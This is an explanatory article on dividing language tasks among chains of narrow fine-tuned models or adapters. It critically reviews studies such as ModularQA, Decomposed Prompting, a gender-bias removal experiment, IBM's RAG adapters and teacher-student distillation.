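# Splitting a Language Task Among Narrow Fine-Tuned Models to Make Its Behaviour Controllable

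## What does it mean to split a text task among narrow models?

Splitting a text task among narrow models means dividing a complex task into parts, training a separate language model on a small set of examples for each part, and connecting the models so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. Proponents expect this to require less training data than a single model would, and to make the system's behaviour easier to predict and correct. The idea comes from ordinary programming, where engineers break a large program into functions that they can test and replace one at a time. Language models are less predictable than functions, and it isn't clear how much of the benefit carries over.

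### Language models, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) set during training. The initial training uses an enormous body of general text and is expensive, so few organisations do it. Most developers adapt a model that has already been trained.

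A developer can adapt a model by few-shot prompting, which means placing worked examples in the input ahead of the new case. This leaves the weights unchanged, and the effect lasts only while the examples remain in the input. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen dataset. It changes the weights, so the effect persists without the examples in the input. The same forty correctly labelled letters could be used for either method, which helps explain why people confuse the two. A developer can read and edit a prompt in a minute, but can't read a change to a billion weights.

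Fine-tuning every weight separately for each part of a job would leave the developer with several full copies of a large model to store and run. An adapter avoids this by adding a small set of weights that specialises a shared base model for one job. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the usual method, which freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices beside them. Where the base model has a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses W + BA. The matrices B and A share a small inner dimension, called the rank, which limits the changes their product can express. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 together hold about 65,500. On GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, the method reduced the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000. Training usually begins with B at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes, so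 the adapter has no effect until training changes B.

A developer can merge an adapter permanently into the base model, or keep it separate and swap it for another when the task changes. Swapping lets several specialists share one base model, and *OLoRA* (2024) lists it among the method's advantages. People had made hundreds of thousands of adapters by the time of *S-LoRA* (2023), which deals with serving thousands of them at once.

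### A letter in three stages

Suppose a telephone company wants to answer its customers' letters automatically. One customer writes that the March bill charged twice for the same line and asks for a refund of the second payment. The company could split the work into three subtasks: classifying the letter by type, extracting the facts, and drafting a reply. Each subtask has its own input, output and measure of success. The company might measure classification by the share of letters labelled correctly, extraction by the share of fields filled in correctly, and drafting by marks from an experienced clerk.

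A stage is the model and instructions that carry out a subtask. The distinction is useful because the company can replace a stage, for example with a better classifier, without changing the subtask. A chain is a sequence of stages in which each output becomes input to a later stage. The interface is the content and format of what one stage passes to the next. Here the classifier might pass on one label from a list of five, and the extractor might pass on a form with fields for the account number, the amount and the date.

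The choice of interface can cause a bad reply even when every stage does its subtask correctly. If the customer mentions a recent death in the family and the form has no field for it, a drafting stage that receives only the label and the form will produce a cheerful reply about billing.

### Four designs that look alike

The same letter could go through any of four systems, and discussions of "splitting the task" often slide from one to another.

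| Design | What the developer trains | How the letter is handled |
|---|---|---|
| One prompted model | Nothing | One request holds all the instructions, and the reply comes straight back |
| A chain of prompts to one model | Nothing | Three requests go to the same weights, each with its own instructions and examples |
| A chain of separately fine-tuned models | A model or adapter for each subtask, on that subtask's dataset | Three sets of specialised weights act in turn |
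| One model trained on all the subtasks | A single set of weights, on the three datasets together | The same weights do every subtask, in one request or several |

Prompted chains and fine-tuned chains both expose their intermediate results, so findings about how people inspect and repair those results in prompted chains may well apply to fine-tuned ones. But research on prompted chains cannot establish that small training sets make models predictable, because a prompted chain has no training set of its own.

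The single model trained on all the subtasks deserves more attention than it gets. It learns from the same examples as the narrow models, but in one set of weights. If it does as well as the chain, the gain came from having examples of the intermediate steps, and separating the models added nothing. Comparing the chain with an end-to-end model, trained only on whole letters and finished replies, can't settle this, because the end-to-end model lacks the intermediate examples as well as the separation.

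### Where the pattern came from

Systems that answer questions by combining distinct modules predate large language models. *Text Modular Networks* (Khot, Khashabi and colleagues, 2020), a direct precursor of the current approach, examined whether a new model could learn to use existing ones by asking them questions in plain text. Its system, ModularQA, combined a question-answering model fine-tuned on SQuAD (a large set of factual questions about short passages), a small calculator program, and a generator that wrote each subquestion and chose which of the other two should answer it. When asked how many years the services sector took to rebound, the system found the year of the rebound, 2003, then the year the sector "started to take a dip", 2002, and sent both to the calculator.

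The dip does not appear in the original question. The generator had to supply a phrase that the answering model could handle, and nobody had written such subquestions for it to learn from. Khot and colleagues therefore worked backwards from the known final answer. They searched the passage for pairs of numbers that would yield it, used another model trained on SQuAD to write questions leading to those numbers, and kept only the questions that the answering model got right. They then trained the generator on the remaining sequences. All the language models in the system were fine-tuned, but the answering model was a general one, not trained specifically for its place in this chain.

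ModularQA scored 87.9 on F1 (overlap with the correct answer, out of 100) on the passage-based arithmetic questions within its scope, while a leading end-to-end model of the day scored 91.6. The gap was wider on questions that draw on two documents, at 61.8 against 75.5. Splitting the task made answers somewhat less accurate but produced a readable record of the steps.

Two years later, *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) dropped the training. A prompted model, the "decomposer", writes a short program of subtasks, and a controller sends each one to its own handler. Most handlers were GPT-3 models with their own few-shot prompts, but a handler could also be a search engine, a trained model or a further decomposition. To join the first letters of "Jack Ryan", the system uses one handler to split the name into words, another to find the letters, and a third to join them.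 The paper compares handlers to a software library because a developer can debug one in isolation and plug the improved version back in.

One of its comparisons separates two things that "splitting" often covers, breaking a task into steps and giving each step its own prompt. The researchers compared a single prompt containing the full step-by-step procedure with a separate prompt for each step. The separate prompts did better at joining letters from several words, even though the procedure was the same. So giving each step its own examples helped, at least with the GPT-3 of 2022, which is much less capable than today's models.

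The advice has since become routine. Google Cloud's *Break down complex tasks into simpler prompts* tells developers that smaller prompts can improve "controllability, debugging, and accuracy", and illustrates this with a chain of prompts that extracts complaints from customer feedback, sorts them and proposes remedies. The example involves no fine-tuning and includes no measurements. It also doesn't distinguish gains in controllability from gains in accuracy, though one can improve without the other.

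### Predictable, controllable and accurate

A model is predictable if someone can tell from its training data and tests how it will behave on new inputs. For a drafting model, this means predicting the properties that matter rather than every word, such as whether a reply will be correct or will promise a refund that the company doesn't owe.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) offers a way to measure how predictable a system is. A predictor, which may be a person or a program, states the probability of success on each new case before the outcome is known. The forecasts can then be scored, for instance with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that all succeed 62.5% of the time. One fails only as the road gets more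 winding, so a simple rule forecasts its results well, while others fail in no pattern that a simple rule can capture.

Suppose two classifiers each label 90% of the letters correctly. The first fails only on letters that contain two complaints, and on all of them, so a clerk who has noticed this can forecast whether each label will be right, for a Brier score of 0. The second fails on a random tenth, so the best forecast is a 90% chance of being right for every letter, which scores 0.09. Only the first classifier lets the company send the doubtful letters to a human. A classifier that is always wrong is also perfectly predictable, so predictability is of little use unless accuracy is reported with it. The score also depends on the forecaster, since a better-equipped one may find a pattern that a clerk misses.

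Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that a model's average score of 79.8% on a mathematics competition does not predict whether it will solve a particular problem, easy or hard. They rated test questions on 18 scales of difficulty and trained a separate predictor on the ratings. It forecast the success of 15 language models on individual questions better than the alternatives they tried, especially on unfamiliar tasks.

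Some researchers define predictability more narrowly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use it to mean whether a system's stated confidence matches its success, and they separately measure consistency, meaning the same result on repeated runs. They tested 15 general models as agents, without fine-tuning them, and found that over two years accuracy had improved greatly but overall reliability only slightly. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. That is mildly encouraging for chains of small specialists, although the small models tested were not narrowly trained.

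A system is controllable if its designer can produce intended changes in behaviour, and can find and stop unwanted ones. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure the first ability. It defines a system as controllable over a range of outputs if a user can reach all of them from every starting point. It separately measures how closely the output matches the request. In one experiment, three small prompted models were asked for stories at chosen levels of formality between 0 and 1. Only two of the three could cover the whole range after five examples and up to five rounds of feedback. Covering the range did not guarantee hitting the requested level. In a related test without examples, even a 14-billion-parameter model missed that level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random output.

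The company needs a separate test of how well its staff can find and stop unwanted behaviour. It could plant known faults in the chain, such as a wrong label or a missing amount, and count the faults that staff trace to the right stage and stop before a reply goes out. Neither test measures accuracy. A drafting model may adopt any tone on request and still get the refund wrong, and a model that answers every letter correctly may be impossible to retrain when the refund policy changes.

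### The argument for splitting

With these terms in place, the case for narrow models comes to four premises, close to the form in which Helland, Gavagnin and de Spindler (2023), in *Divide et Impera*, stated it before trying it on gender-biased sentences:

1. A subtask is simpler than the whole task.
2. Because it is simpler, its fine-tuning dataset can be small.
3. Because the dataset is small, the resulting model is easier to predict.
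4. Because each model is easier to predict, the chain is easier to control.

Each link can fail while the others hold.

Splitting a task does not always produce easy subtasks. In *Decomposed Prompting*, picking out the letter at a given position in a word was still too hard for GPT-3, so the researchers had to split that step again. A task can also be split badly. Khot and colleagues traced 53.3% of ModularQA's errors on the arithmetic questions to the decomposition and 33.3% to the models that answered the subquestions.

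Splitting a task may allow smaller datasets because each one has fewer combinations to cover. If letters come in five kinds, concern four products, and call for three tones of reply, a single dataset that covers every combination needs at least 60 examples, whereas separate datasets for kind, product and tone could need only 12. This works only if the three are independent. If the right tone depends on the kind of complaint and the product, the drafting stage's dataset has to cover the combinations again. ModularQA trailed the end-to-end model with all 14,448 training questions, but led by 87.0 to 85.4 with 2,596. This is some evidence that splitting reduces the data needed, though the lead was small and on one kind of question, and the system also had a calculator.

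The step from a small dataset to a predictable model is the weakest of the four. A person can read all forty examples and form an expectation of what the model should do. But a fine-tuned model's behaviour comes mostly from its earlier training on general text, which nobody has read in full, and forty examples leave much uncertain about how the model will handle letters unlike any of them.

Control over the chain depends on how the stages fit together as well as on each stage alone. ModularQA normally searched among several possible subquestions. When it took only the most likely one at each step, its score on the arithmetic questions fell from 87.9 to 60.2, mainly because the answering model often couldn't handle a reasonable subquestion. The telephone company would have the same problem if it added a sixth kind of letter. The classifier might learn the new label from a handful of examples,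 but the drafting stage would then receive a label that appears nowhere in its own dataset.

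## What did the gender-bias experiment do and show?

Helland and colleagues presented their test of the argument in June 2023, in a six-page paper at a Swiss conference on text analytics. They built a system that removes gender bias from English sentences, and it did far better when the job was split into three subtasks than when one model did everything. But they probably didn't fine-tune any of the models, and the designs they compared differed in other ways besides the number of stages.

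### Why one dataset must cover every combination

Helland and colleagues first consider a model that answers questions about a specialist subject. If the answer should also depend on context, such as the topic, the mood of the question or the asker's education, the dataset must cover every combination of context, content and wording, much as with the telephone company's letters. They argue that such a dataset is tedious to compile and that its complexity makes the model's responses harder to predict.

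The experiment used gender bias because the right correction depends on both the type of bias and the words that express it. It covered three types. Explicit gender bias is a gendered word for something that has no gender, such as "mankind" for humanity. Gender generalisation is a gendered pronoun for a person who could be anyone. Benevolent sexism is a well-meant remark that rests on a stereotype, such as praise for women's natural gift for caring.

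Splitting the task by type only partly solves the problem of combinations. Each rewriting model handles one type of bias, but it must still handle any words that might carry that bias, and it has only ten examples to learn from. The design relies on the base model's general knowledge of English to cover cases outside those examples. Splitting does reduce the work of adding a new type, which requires two more models and some extra examples for the classifier but no changes to the other models.

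### One sentence through seven models

Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, give a suitable sentence from Wikipedia: "A lead programmer usually spends his career mired in obscurity." If every stage worked as intended, it would go through the system like this:

1. The classifier picks one of four labels: the three types of bias, or "no bias". Here the right label is gender generalisation, because "his" assumes that programmers are men.
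2. The label selects one of three extraction models, which picks out the biased term, "his".
3. The label also selects one of three rewriting models. It receives the original sentence together with "his", and produces something like the Wikipedia editor's version, "Lead programmers often spend their careers mired in obscurity."
4. The new sentence goes back to the classifier. If the label is now "no bias", the process stops. Otherwise it starts again.

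The loop is there because a sentence can contain several biases and each pass treats only one. If the sentence had also called the programmer a "craftsman", it would have needed a second pass through the models for explicit bias.

The classifier has the most influence of the seven models. If it picks the wrong type, the sentence goes to the wrong extractor and the wrong rewriter. If it wrongly picks "no bias", the system returns the sentence unchanged. A mistake by the extractor may do less harm, since the rewriter also has the full sentence.

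### The test and its scores

The sentences came from Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" edits, in which a volunteer rewrites a sentence that someone has reported as biased. Helland and colleagues kept the 45,539 pairs of sentences that contained gendered pronouns. From these, they labelled 40 sentences by hand to use as examples and 92 for testing. Every model was davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, accessed through OpenAI's online service. The classifier had 40 examples, ten for each label, and the other six models had ten each, for a total of 100 input-output pairs, apparently all built from the same 40 sentences.

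The experiment compared this system with two simpler ones. In the first, a single model rewrote the sentence in one step. In the second, one model identified the type of bias and a model for that type rewrote the sentence, with no extraction in between.

They report the results as F1 scores. For a classifier that flags biased sentences, precision (P) is the share of flagged sentences that are biased, and recall (R) is the share of biased sentences that it flags. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R), so it is low whenever either one is low. A poor classifier can still have a fairly high F1. *From Detection to Mitigation* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives results from a contest on gender bias in Chinese text, where half of the 400 test sentences were biased. One team's detector had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.552, so it caught all 200 biased sentences and wrongly flagged about 162 of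 the others. Its F1 was 0.712, compared with 0.667 for flagging every sentence.

The meaning of F1 is less clear for a rewritten sentence, and Helland and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it. They counted a rewrite as successful if it replaced the biased terms with unbiased ones and left an unbiased sentence. All twelve of their published scores match simple success rates on 68 biased sentences, and the table below adds success counts reconstructed from the scores.

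| Type of bias | One model | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent sexism | 0.09 (2 of 23) | 0.57 (13 of 23) | 0.87 (20 of 23) |
| Explicit gender bias | 0.18 (4 of 22) | 0.27 (6 of 22) | 0.95 (21 of 22) |
| Gender generalisation | 0.65 (15 of 23) | 0.87 (20 of 23) | 0.91 (21 of 23) |
| All three types | 0.31 (21 of 68) | 0.57 (39 of 68) | 0.91 (62 of 68) |

The paper reports a gain of 100% from one model to two stages and another 50% from two stages to three, but the gains calculated from the overall scores are about 84% and 60%.

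If the counts are right, chance in which sentences were tested doesn't explain the difference between two stages and three. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 46% to 68% with two stages and 82% to 96% with three. The results for individual types of bias are less certain. Adding the extraction stage fixed 15 more sentences with explicit bias and seven more with benevolent sexism, but only one more with gender generalisation. Helland and colleagues suggest that subtler forms of bias need more extensive treatment. That may be true of benevolent sexism, but explicit bias gained the most from extraction, even though it is often confined to one conspicuous word.

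The other 24 test sentences were presumably free of bias. The paper gives no score for unbiased sentences, so readers can't tell how often the system rewrites a sentence that needed no correction, which anyone who wanted to control the system would need to know.

### The word-embedding measure

A second measure doesn't depend on judging each rewrite. A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers (a vector), arranged so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. Helland and colleagues took a list of professions and a list of descriptive words, and for each word w calculated

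cos(w, she) − cos(w, he),

where cos is the cosine similarity between two vectors. A word equally close to "she" and "he" gets zero. They squared these gaps and averaged them, so a lower result means less gendered vocabulary.

After treatment by the three-stage system, the average gap in the test set fell from 0.0207 to 0.0156 (about 25%) for professions and from 0.0085 to 0.0065 (about 24%) for descriptive words. Both changes are in the right direction, but the test set contained only eight of the listed professions and seven of the descriptive words. If each word counts once, deleting one profession with a gap of about 0.24 would account for the whole fall for professions.

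The measure also misses the most ordinary kind of correction, changing a pronoun, because the vector for "programmer" is the same whether the next words are "his career" or "their career". The paper gives no results on this measure for the two simpler designs, so it can't show that splitting the task helped.

### Were the models fine-tuned?

The paper's introduction uses "fine-tuning" in the usual sense, but the description of the experiment seems to use it to mean putting examples in the prompt. It refers to 40 examples "given in the prompt as fine-tuning dataset" and attributes the better results partly to handling each type separately, which "allows the prompt to contain more examples".

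That last remark makes sense only for few-shot prompting, because a prompt has to fit into the model's input and a fine-tuning dataset doesn't. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, says that the model's input typically has room for 10 to 100 examples, while fine-tuning typically takes thousands or more. Sets of 10 and 40 are much closer to the range for prompting. Actual fine-tuning was available at the time, and OpenAI's *Customizing GPT-3 for your application* (2021) said that the benefits began to appear with fewer than 100 examples. But Helland and colleagues report only settings for generating text, such as a temperature of 0.2 (which keeps randomness low), and none for training.

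The experiment therefore probably used few-shot prompting, though the wording leaves some doubt. If it did, the seven "models" were one set of weights with seven different prompts. The experiment would still be evidence that splitting a task can help, but not that small training sets make models predictable.

### Other explanations for the gap

Helland and colleagues used their own bias classifier, the same one that ends the loop, as a further check on the results, because a rewrite can be good without matching the Wikipedia editor's. But the three-stage system keeps rewriting until that classifier finds no bias, so any sentence that leaves the loop has already passed this check, while the single model had one attempt and no feedback from the classifier. The three-stage system scored below 1.00, so either the classifier's approval wasn't enough to count as a success or some sentences never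 left the loop. Helland and colleagues don't report how many successes matched the editor's version and how many depended on the classifier's approval.

The designs also seem to have had different numbers of examples. In the larger systems, each rewriting model had ten examples of its own type of bias. The paper doesn't give the number for the single model, but if it also had ten, it had only about three for each type. Some of the gain from one model to two stages may therefore come from the extra examples. This is less of a problem when comparing two stages with three, since both could give each rewriter ten examples. But the three-stage system had extra information, because someone had marked the biased terms in its examples.

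The order of the examples in a prompt can also strongly affect a model's accuracy. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four examples of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and tried them in every possible order. Accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4%. The variation persisted with 16 examples, and could remain high in larger models. One cause was a tendency to repeat labels from near the end of the prompt, which could matter a lot for a classifier whose 40 examples come in four groups. The 39-point range in that experiment is larger than the 34-point gap between two stages and three. The comparison is loose because Zhao and colleagues used a smaller model on a different task, but it shows why one run with one set of prompts isn't enough. Helland and colleagues report no repeated runs.

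They also describe a method for scoring each stage separately but don't give the scores, so readers can't tell how often the classifier chose the wrong type, or whether the later stages recovered when it did. They say in the abstract that the approach increases controllability, but they didn't measure it. They measured how well the system removed bias, which is a kind of accuracy.

### Earlier and later work on the same task

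Pryzant and colleagues had run a better-controlled comparison four years earlier, also on Wikipedia's neutrality edits, but for slanted language in general. They trained their models on nearly 54,000 sentence pairs. One system rewrote the sentence directly. The other had a detector that gave each word a probability p of being biased, and an editor that rewrote the sentence. They connected the detector to the editor by changing the editor's internal representation of each word from h to h + p·v, where v is a learned vector that marks words for change.

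The two-part system reproduced the Wikipedia editor's exact correction 45.8% of the time, and the direct system 44.9%. Human raters, who didn't know which sentence was the original, found that the two-part system removed somewhat more bias, while the direct one wrote more fluently and stayed closer to the original meaning. Pryzant and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner. Helland and colleagues found a far larger benefit from splitting. But the two parts here were not separate like the stages of a chain, because Pryzant and colleagues trained each one alone and then trained both further as a single system. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) adds that these experiments covered only single-word corrections, arguably an easier task than correcting several words, so there may have been less for splitting to improve.

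Pryzant and colleagues also tested the control that a two-part system offers by overriding the detector and choosing which word to change. In a sentence about an "assassination" and a "massacre", they could make the system soften "assassination" to "killing" or "massacre" to "incident". In another sentence, they chose "misapplied" and the system replaced it with "shown", which made the sentence nonsensical. They give only a handful of examples and no success rate, but this is still a more direct test of control than anything in the 2023 experiment.

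The same three-part division appears in research on Chinese. *CORGI-PM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents 32,900 labelled sentences and sets three tasks: detecting gender bias, classifying it and removing it. The 2025 contest used this collection. Wu and colleagues, who came fourth, built the closest counterpart to the 2023 system. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA and gave the rewriting stage the bias type that the classification stage predicted. Their classification score was only 0.453, so the rewriting stage must often have received a wrong or incomplete label. They didn't test whether correct labels, or none, would have improved the rewrites.

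The winners, Cheng, Zan and colleagues (2025), started from the same 7-billion-parameter model in *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models*. Ordinary fine-tuning on thousands of examples raised its detection score only from 0.69 to 0.72, and its classification score from 0.58 to 0.59. Their full method reached 0.87 and 0.68, but without written reasoning the scores fell back to 0.72 and 0.59. For detection, the model first named the social group and what the sentence attributed to it, then decided whether that idea was biased, and finally whether the sentence expressed agreement with it. One model did all of these steps in a single response, so at least some of the benefit of dividing a task may be available without separate models.

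Neither team compared a chain with a single model on the whole task, so their results don't confirm or refute the 2023 finding. Neither a replication of that experiment nor the fuller paper its authors promised seems to have been published.

### What a fair repetition would need

No one can repeat the experiment exactly anymore. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the shutdown of davinci on 4 January 2024, along with all the versions that customers had fine-tuned from it. OpenAI will also stop accepting new jobs on its self-serve fine-tuning platform on 6 January 2027. A model with downloadable weights would be better for a new experiment, because other researchers could still run it years later.

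Every design should use the same base model and the same sentences, labelled with the type of bias and the biased terms. The single model would then learn to write out the type and the terms before it rewrites the sentence, as the chain does across its stages. It should also run inside the same loop, so that it gets as many attempts as the chain. The final scoring should go to human raters who don't know which design produced each sentence, or at least to a classifier that none of the designs uses.

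The researchers should repeat each design many times, varying the examples and their order, both with the examples in the prompt and with fine-tuning on them. They should score each stage separately and include plenty of sentences that need no correction. To test control, they could ask for a specific change, such as leaving direct quotations alone. They would count how many new examples each design needs to make that change, and how many sentences it gets wrong that it used to handle correctly.

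## How is a chain of narrow models built?

A developer building a chain decides where to split the task into stages, defines what each stage passes on, collects examples, chooses a base model, trains the stages, and tests them separately and then together. The order is loose, since the final tests can show that a split was in the wrong place.

*A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald et al., 2025) describes how IBM built the parts of such a chain. The system answers questions using retrieval-augmented generation, which means searching a collection of documents for relevant passages and writing an answer based on them. IBM fine-tuned five LoRA adapters for it, all on the same 8-billion-parameter model, Granite 3.2. One adapter rewrites the user's question to suit the search, and another judges whether the passages contain an answer. The other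 three estimate how likely the answer is to be correct, flag sentences that the passages don't support, and add citations. The base model writes the answer from a prompt, without an adapter. IBM has released the adapters publicly, but the published tests use benchmark questions rather than questions from real customers.

### Where to cut

In a good split, a person or a program can check what one stage passes to the next. In one of IBM's examples, a user who has been discussing the head of Apple asks "and for Microsoft?", and the rewriting adapter turns this into "Who is the CEO of Microsoft?" Anyone who has read the conversation can see whether the rewrite is right. If the telephone company instead split its task into "think about the letter" and "write the reply", the first stage would produce notes with no right answer to check them against.

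The intermediate output also has to carry everything that the later stages need. Call the original input x, the intermediate output z and the right final output y. The cut loses nothing if

P(y | x, z) = P(y | z),

which means that someone who already has z learns nothing more about the right output by seeing x as well. The telephone company's form failed this test when it had no field for a death in the family. IBM avoids much of the problem by sending the rewritten question only to the search. The model that writes the answer still receives the whole conversation. Showing a later stage the original input in this way is called re-grounding.

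Finally, the intermediate output has to be cheap to label. A company may have an archive of letters and replies, but it's unlikely to have correctly completed extraction forms. For the rewriting adapter, IBM worked with an outside company whose annotators wrote conversations with two versions of the last question, one that depended on the conversation and one that stood alone. For citations, IBM could generate the examples automatically.

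A cut that does well on one of these criteria may do badly on another. A single label is easy to collect and check, but it omits nearly everything in the letter. A full summary keeps more but takes more work to write and check. If every cut does badly on at least one criterion, the developer may do better to leave the task whole.

### Cuts that a model chooses

People decided how to divide the task in IBM's system, so every question passes through the same stages. Mathematics problems don't all divide in the same places. In *Small Language Models Fine-tuned to Coordinate Larger Language Models Improve Complex Reasoning*, Juneja, Dutta and colleagues (2023) trained a model, the decomposer, to choose how to divide each problem. In their system, DaSLaM, the decomposer has 13 billion parameters and was fine-tuned with LoRA. The solver is usually a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model, which they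 prompted but did not fine-tune.

The solver first attempts the whole problem and writes out its reasoning. The decomposer reads the problem and the attempt, and writes a series of subquestions. The solver answers these one at a time, then tries the original problem again with its answers in its context.

Juneja and colleagues trained the decomposer in two steps. They first used the OpenAI model to write subquestions for 7,000 problems that already had worked solutions. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which the decomposer produces subquestions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its weights to increase it. The reward was the sum of five scores. One was for a correct final answer, and another was for subquestions that covered the nouns and numbers in the problem, a rough test of whether they include enough of the problem's information. The other three were for relevant answers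 to the subquestions, operations in the right order, and reasoning closer to the worked solution.

The table gives the percentage of problems the large solver got right on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice word problems, and on two parts of MATH, a harder collection.

| Who chooses the subquestions | AQuA | Number theory | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the solver reasons step by step) | 41.6 | 14.4 | 14.2 |
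| The large model, prompted | 45.4 | 14.2 | 22.0 |
| The small model, fine-tuned, without seeing the solver's attempt | 53.2 | 18.4 | 19.0 |
| The small model, fine-tuned, after seeing the attempt | 54.5 | 26.1 | 21.4 |

When shown the attempt, the small fine-tuned decomposer beat the large prompted one on seven of the eight sets of problems, all except geometry. This is good evidence that a narrow model can do a subtask better than a much larger general one, at least among the models of 2023. The fine-tuned model had the advantage of training on other problems from the same collections. But it also helped on questions from India's engineering entrance exam, which were not used in training. There, the solver's scores in physics and mathematics rose from about 10, roughly what guessing would earn, to about 22.

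A learned cut makes it hard to keep stages narrow, because the solver has to handle whatever subquestions the decomposer writes. Developers can't list these beforehand, so they can't collect a small dataset for each or test them one by one. The decomposer also writes all its subquestions before the solver has answered any of them. Among the failures, Juneja and colleagues found subquestions that the solver couldn't readily answer at that point. A fixed cut adapts less well to unusual problems, but it gives each stage a known job, and the argument for predictability depends on that.

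### What one stage passes to the next

One stage can pass free text to the next, which can carry any information, including details the developer didn't plan for. But the next stage has to interpret the text, and a program can check very little of it. A fixed schema lists the fields and the values each may take, so a program can check the output and the next stage has less to interpret, but it can carry only the information the developer planned for.

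IBM's adapters fall at several points between the two. The answerability adapter outputs one of two words. The adapter that checks for unsupported sentences gives each sentence a range on a scale from 0 to 1, or "NA" where it can't assign one. The rewriting adapter outputs the new question as free text in a single field of JSON, a common format for labelled data.

The citation adapter has the most careful design. An ordinary program splits the documents and the answer into sentences and numbers them. For each sentence of the answer, the adapter outputs only the numbers of the document sentences that support it, and the program looks up the original words, so the model can't misquote a source. The program can also reject a number that doesn't exist, but it can't check whether a cited sentence supports the claim, because a schema helps much less with checking an output's truth than its form.

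Fine-tuning a model on one format should make it deviate from that format less often, but developers still have to handle the cases where it does. IBM's sample code for the rewriting adapter includes a fallback that extracts the question from the text when the JSON is malformed.

The telephone company could combine the two approaches, with fixed fields for the account number and the amount, and one free-text field for anything else that should affect the reply. The drafting stage would need training examples in which the free-text field contains something important, or it might learn to ignore that field.

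### Where the examples come from

A company that already runs a system built on a large general model can collect examples from it. Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, set out a procedure for doing this with agents, which are programs that carry out a job through many calls to language models and other tools. They argue that small models could handle most of these calls. By "small" they mean a model that runs on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 covered most models under 10 billion parameters. The procedure has six steps:

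1. Log the agent's calls, except those in which it deals directly with a user. Record the prompt, the output and any use of tools.
2. After collecting enough examples, remove or disguise personal and confidential information.
3. Group similar calls with a clustering algorithm to find jobs that recur, such as summarising one type of document.
4. Choose one or more small models to try for each job, considering their abilities, benchmark results, licences and memory needs.
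5. Fine-tune each model on the examples for its job, using LoRA or changing all the weights.
6. Retrain the models on new logs from time to time, along with the router that decides which model gets each call.

This procedure divides the task according to the calls the agent already makes. Clustering can find frequent, similar calls, but it can't determine whether their outputs can be checked or contain enough information for the next stage. The procedure also has no step for comparing a new specialist with the large model it replaces, which seems a serious omission. Belcak and colleagues estimate that specialists could reliably take over about 60%, 40% and 70% of the calls in three open-source agents, but they based these figures on judgements about what the calls involve and trained no models to test them.

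Belcak and colleagues give 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a rule of thumb for "enough" in the second step. This seems inconsistent with the argument for small datasets, and with the ten examples that most of Helland and colleagues' models received. But they describe that many as sufficient, so fewer may do. It's also unclear whether the figure applies to each specialist or to the whole log before clustering. Apple gives app developers a lower estimate for training an adapter, 100 to 1,000 examples for basic tasks and at least 5,000 for complex ones.

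The difference also affects whether anyone can read the whole dataset. At 30 seconds each, a person could read forty examples in 20 minutes, but 10,000 would take 83 hours. A developer with 10,000 examples knows them mainly through samples and statistics, and so loses the simplest reason for expecting a narrow model to be predictable, which is that somebody has read everything it was fine-tuned on.

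### Training on a larger model's outputs

Logged calls are a special case of a common method, in which a large model (the teacher) produces the outputs that a small one (the student) learns to reproduce. For each input x and teacher's output t, training adjusts the student to reduce

−log p(t | x),

where p(t | x) is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's output. The correct answer appears nowhere in this expression. If the teacher regularly leaves out the date of a disputed payment, the student gets a better score by leaving it out too.

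A developer can reduce the problem by filtering the outputs before training. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Apple, 2024) describes how Apple built an adapter for summarising emails, messages and notifications on a phone. Apple's larger server model wrote summaries, and Apple discarded those that broke rules on things like length, format and point of view. Other models then screened for subtler faults, such as statements that didn't follow from the original. The filters left about a tenth of the examples.

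Developers can use a teacher model's outputs to reduce weaknesses in the student's base model. Apple's phone model, which has about 3 billion parameters, tended to follow instructions or answer questions in a message instead of summarising it. The server model didn't have this fault, so Apple searched for messages containing such text, had the server model summarise them, and added the results to the training data to reduce the problem.

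So the student is most likely to inherit faults that the teacher shows consistently and the filters can't detect. Occasional errors are less of a danger, because the other examples outweigh them. A filter that uses the teacher itself, or a model with similar training, may well miss the consistent faults. Juneja and colleagues had a further safeguard, since their teacher was given a worked solution when it wrote the subquestions, which made its task easier than the student's.

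The same risk arises when a model or program supplies only the labels. IBM used an automatic method to label the sentences on which it trained its adapter for unsupported statements, so the adapter could have learned to repeat that method's mistakes. A test on data labelled another way can reveal them. On an outside benchmark, the adapter scored an F1 of 72.2, against 45.6 for a prompted GPT-4 Turbo and 68.2 for an older fine-tuned model with 13 billion parameters. Its precision was 67.6%, so about a third of the answers it flagged contained no unsupported statements.

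### One base model, many adapters

The choice of base model depends partly on the hardware. Apple needed a model that would fit on a phone, so it compressed the weights from 16 bits each to an average of 3.7. The compressed model takes up roughly 1.3 gigabytes, while a typical adapter takes up tens of megabytes. Thirty separate copies of the model would need nearly 40 gigabytes, whereas one copy with thirty 40-megabyte adapters would need about 2.5 gigabytes.

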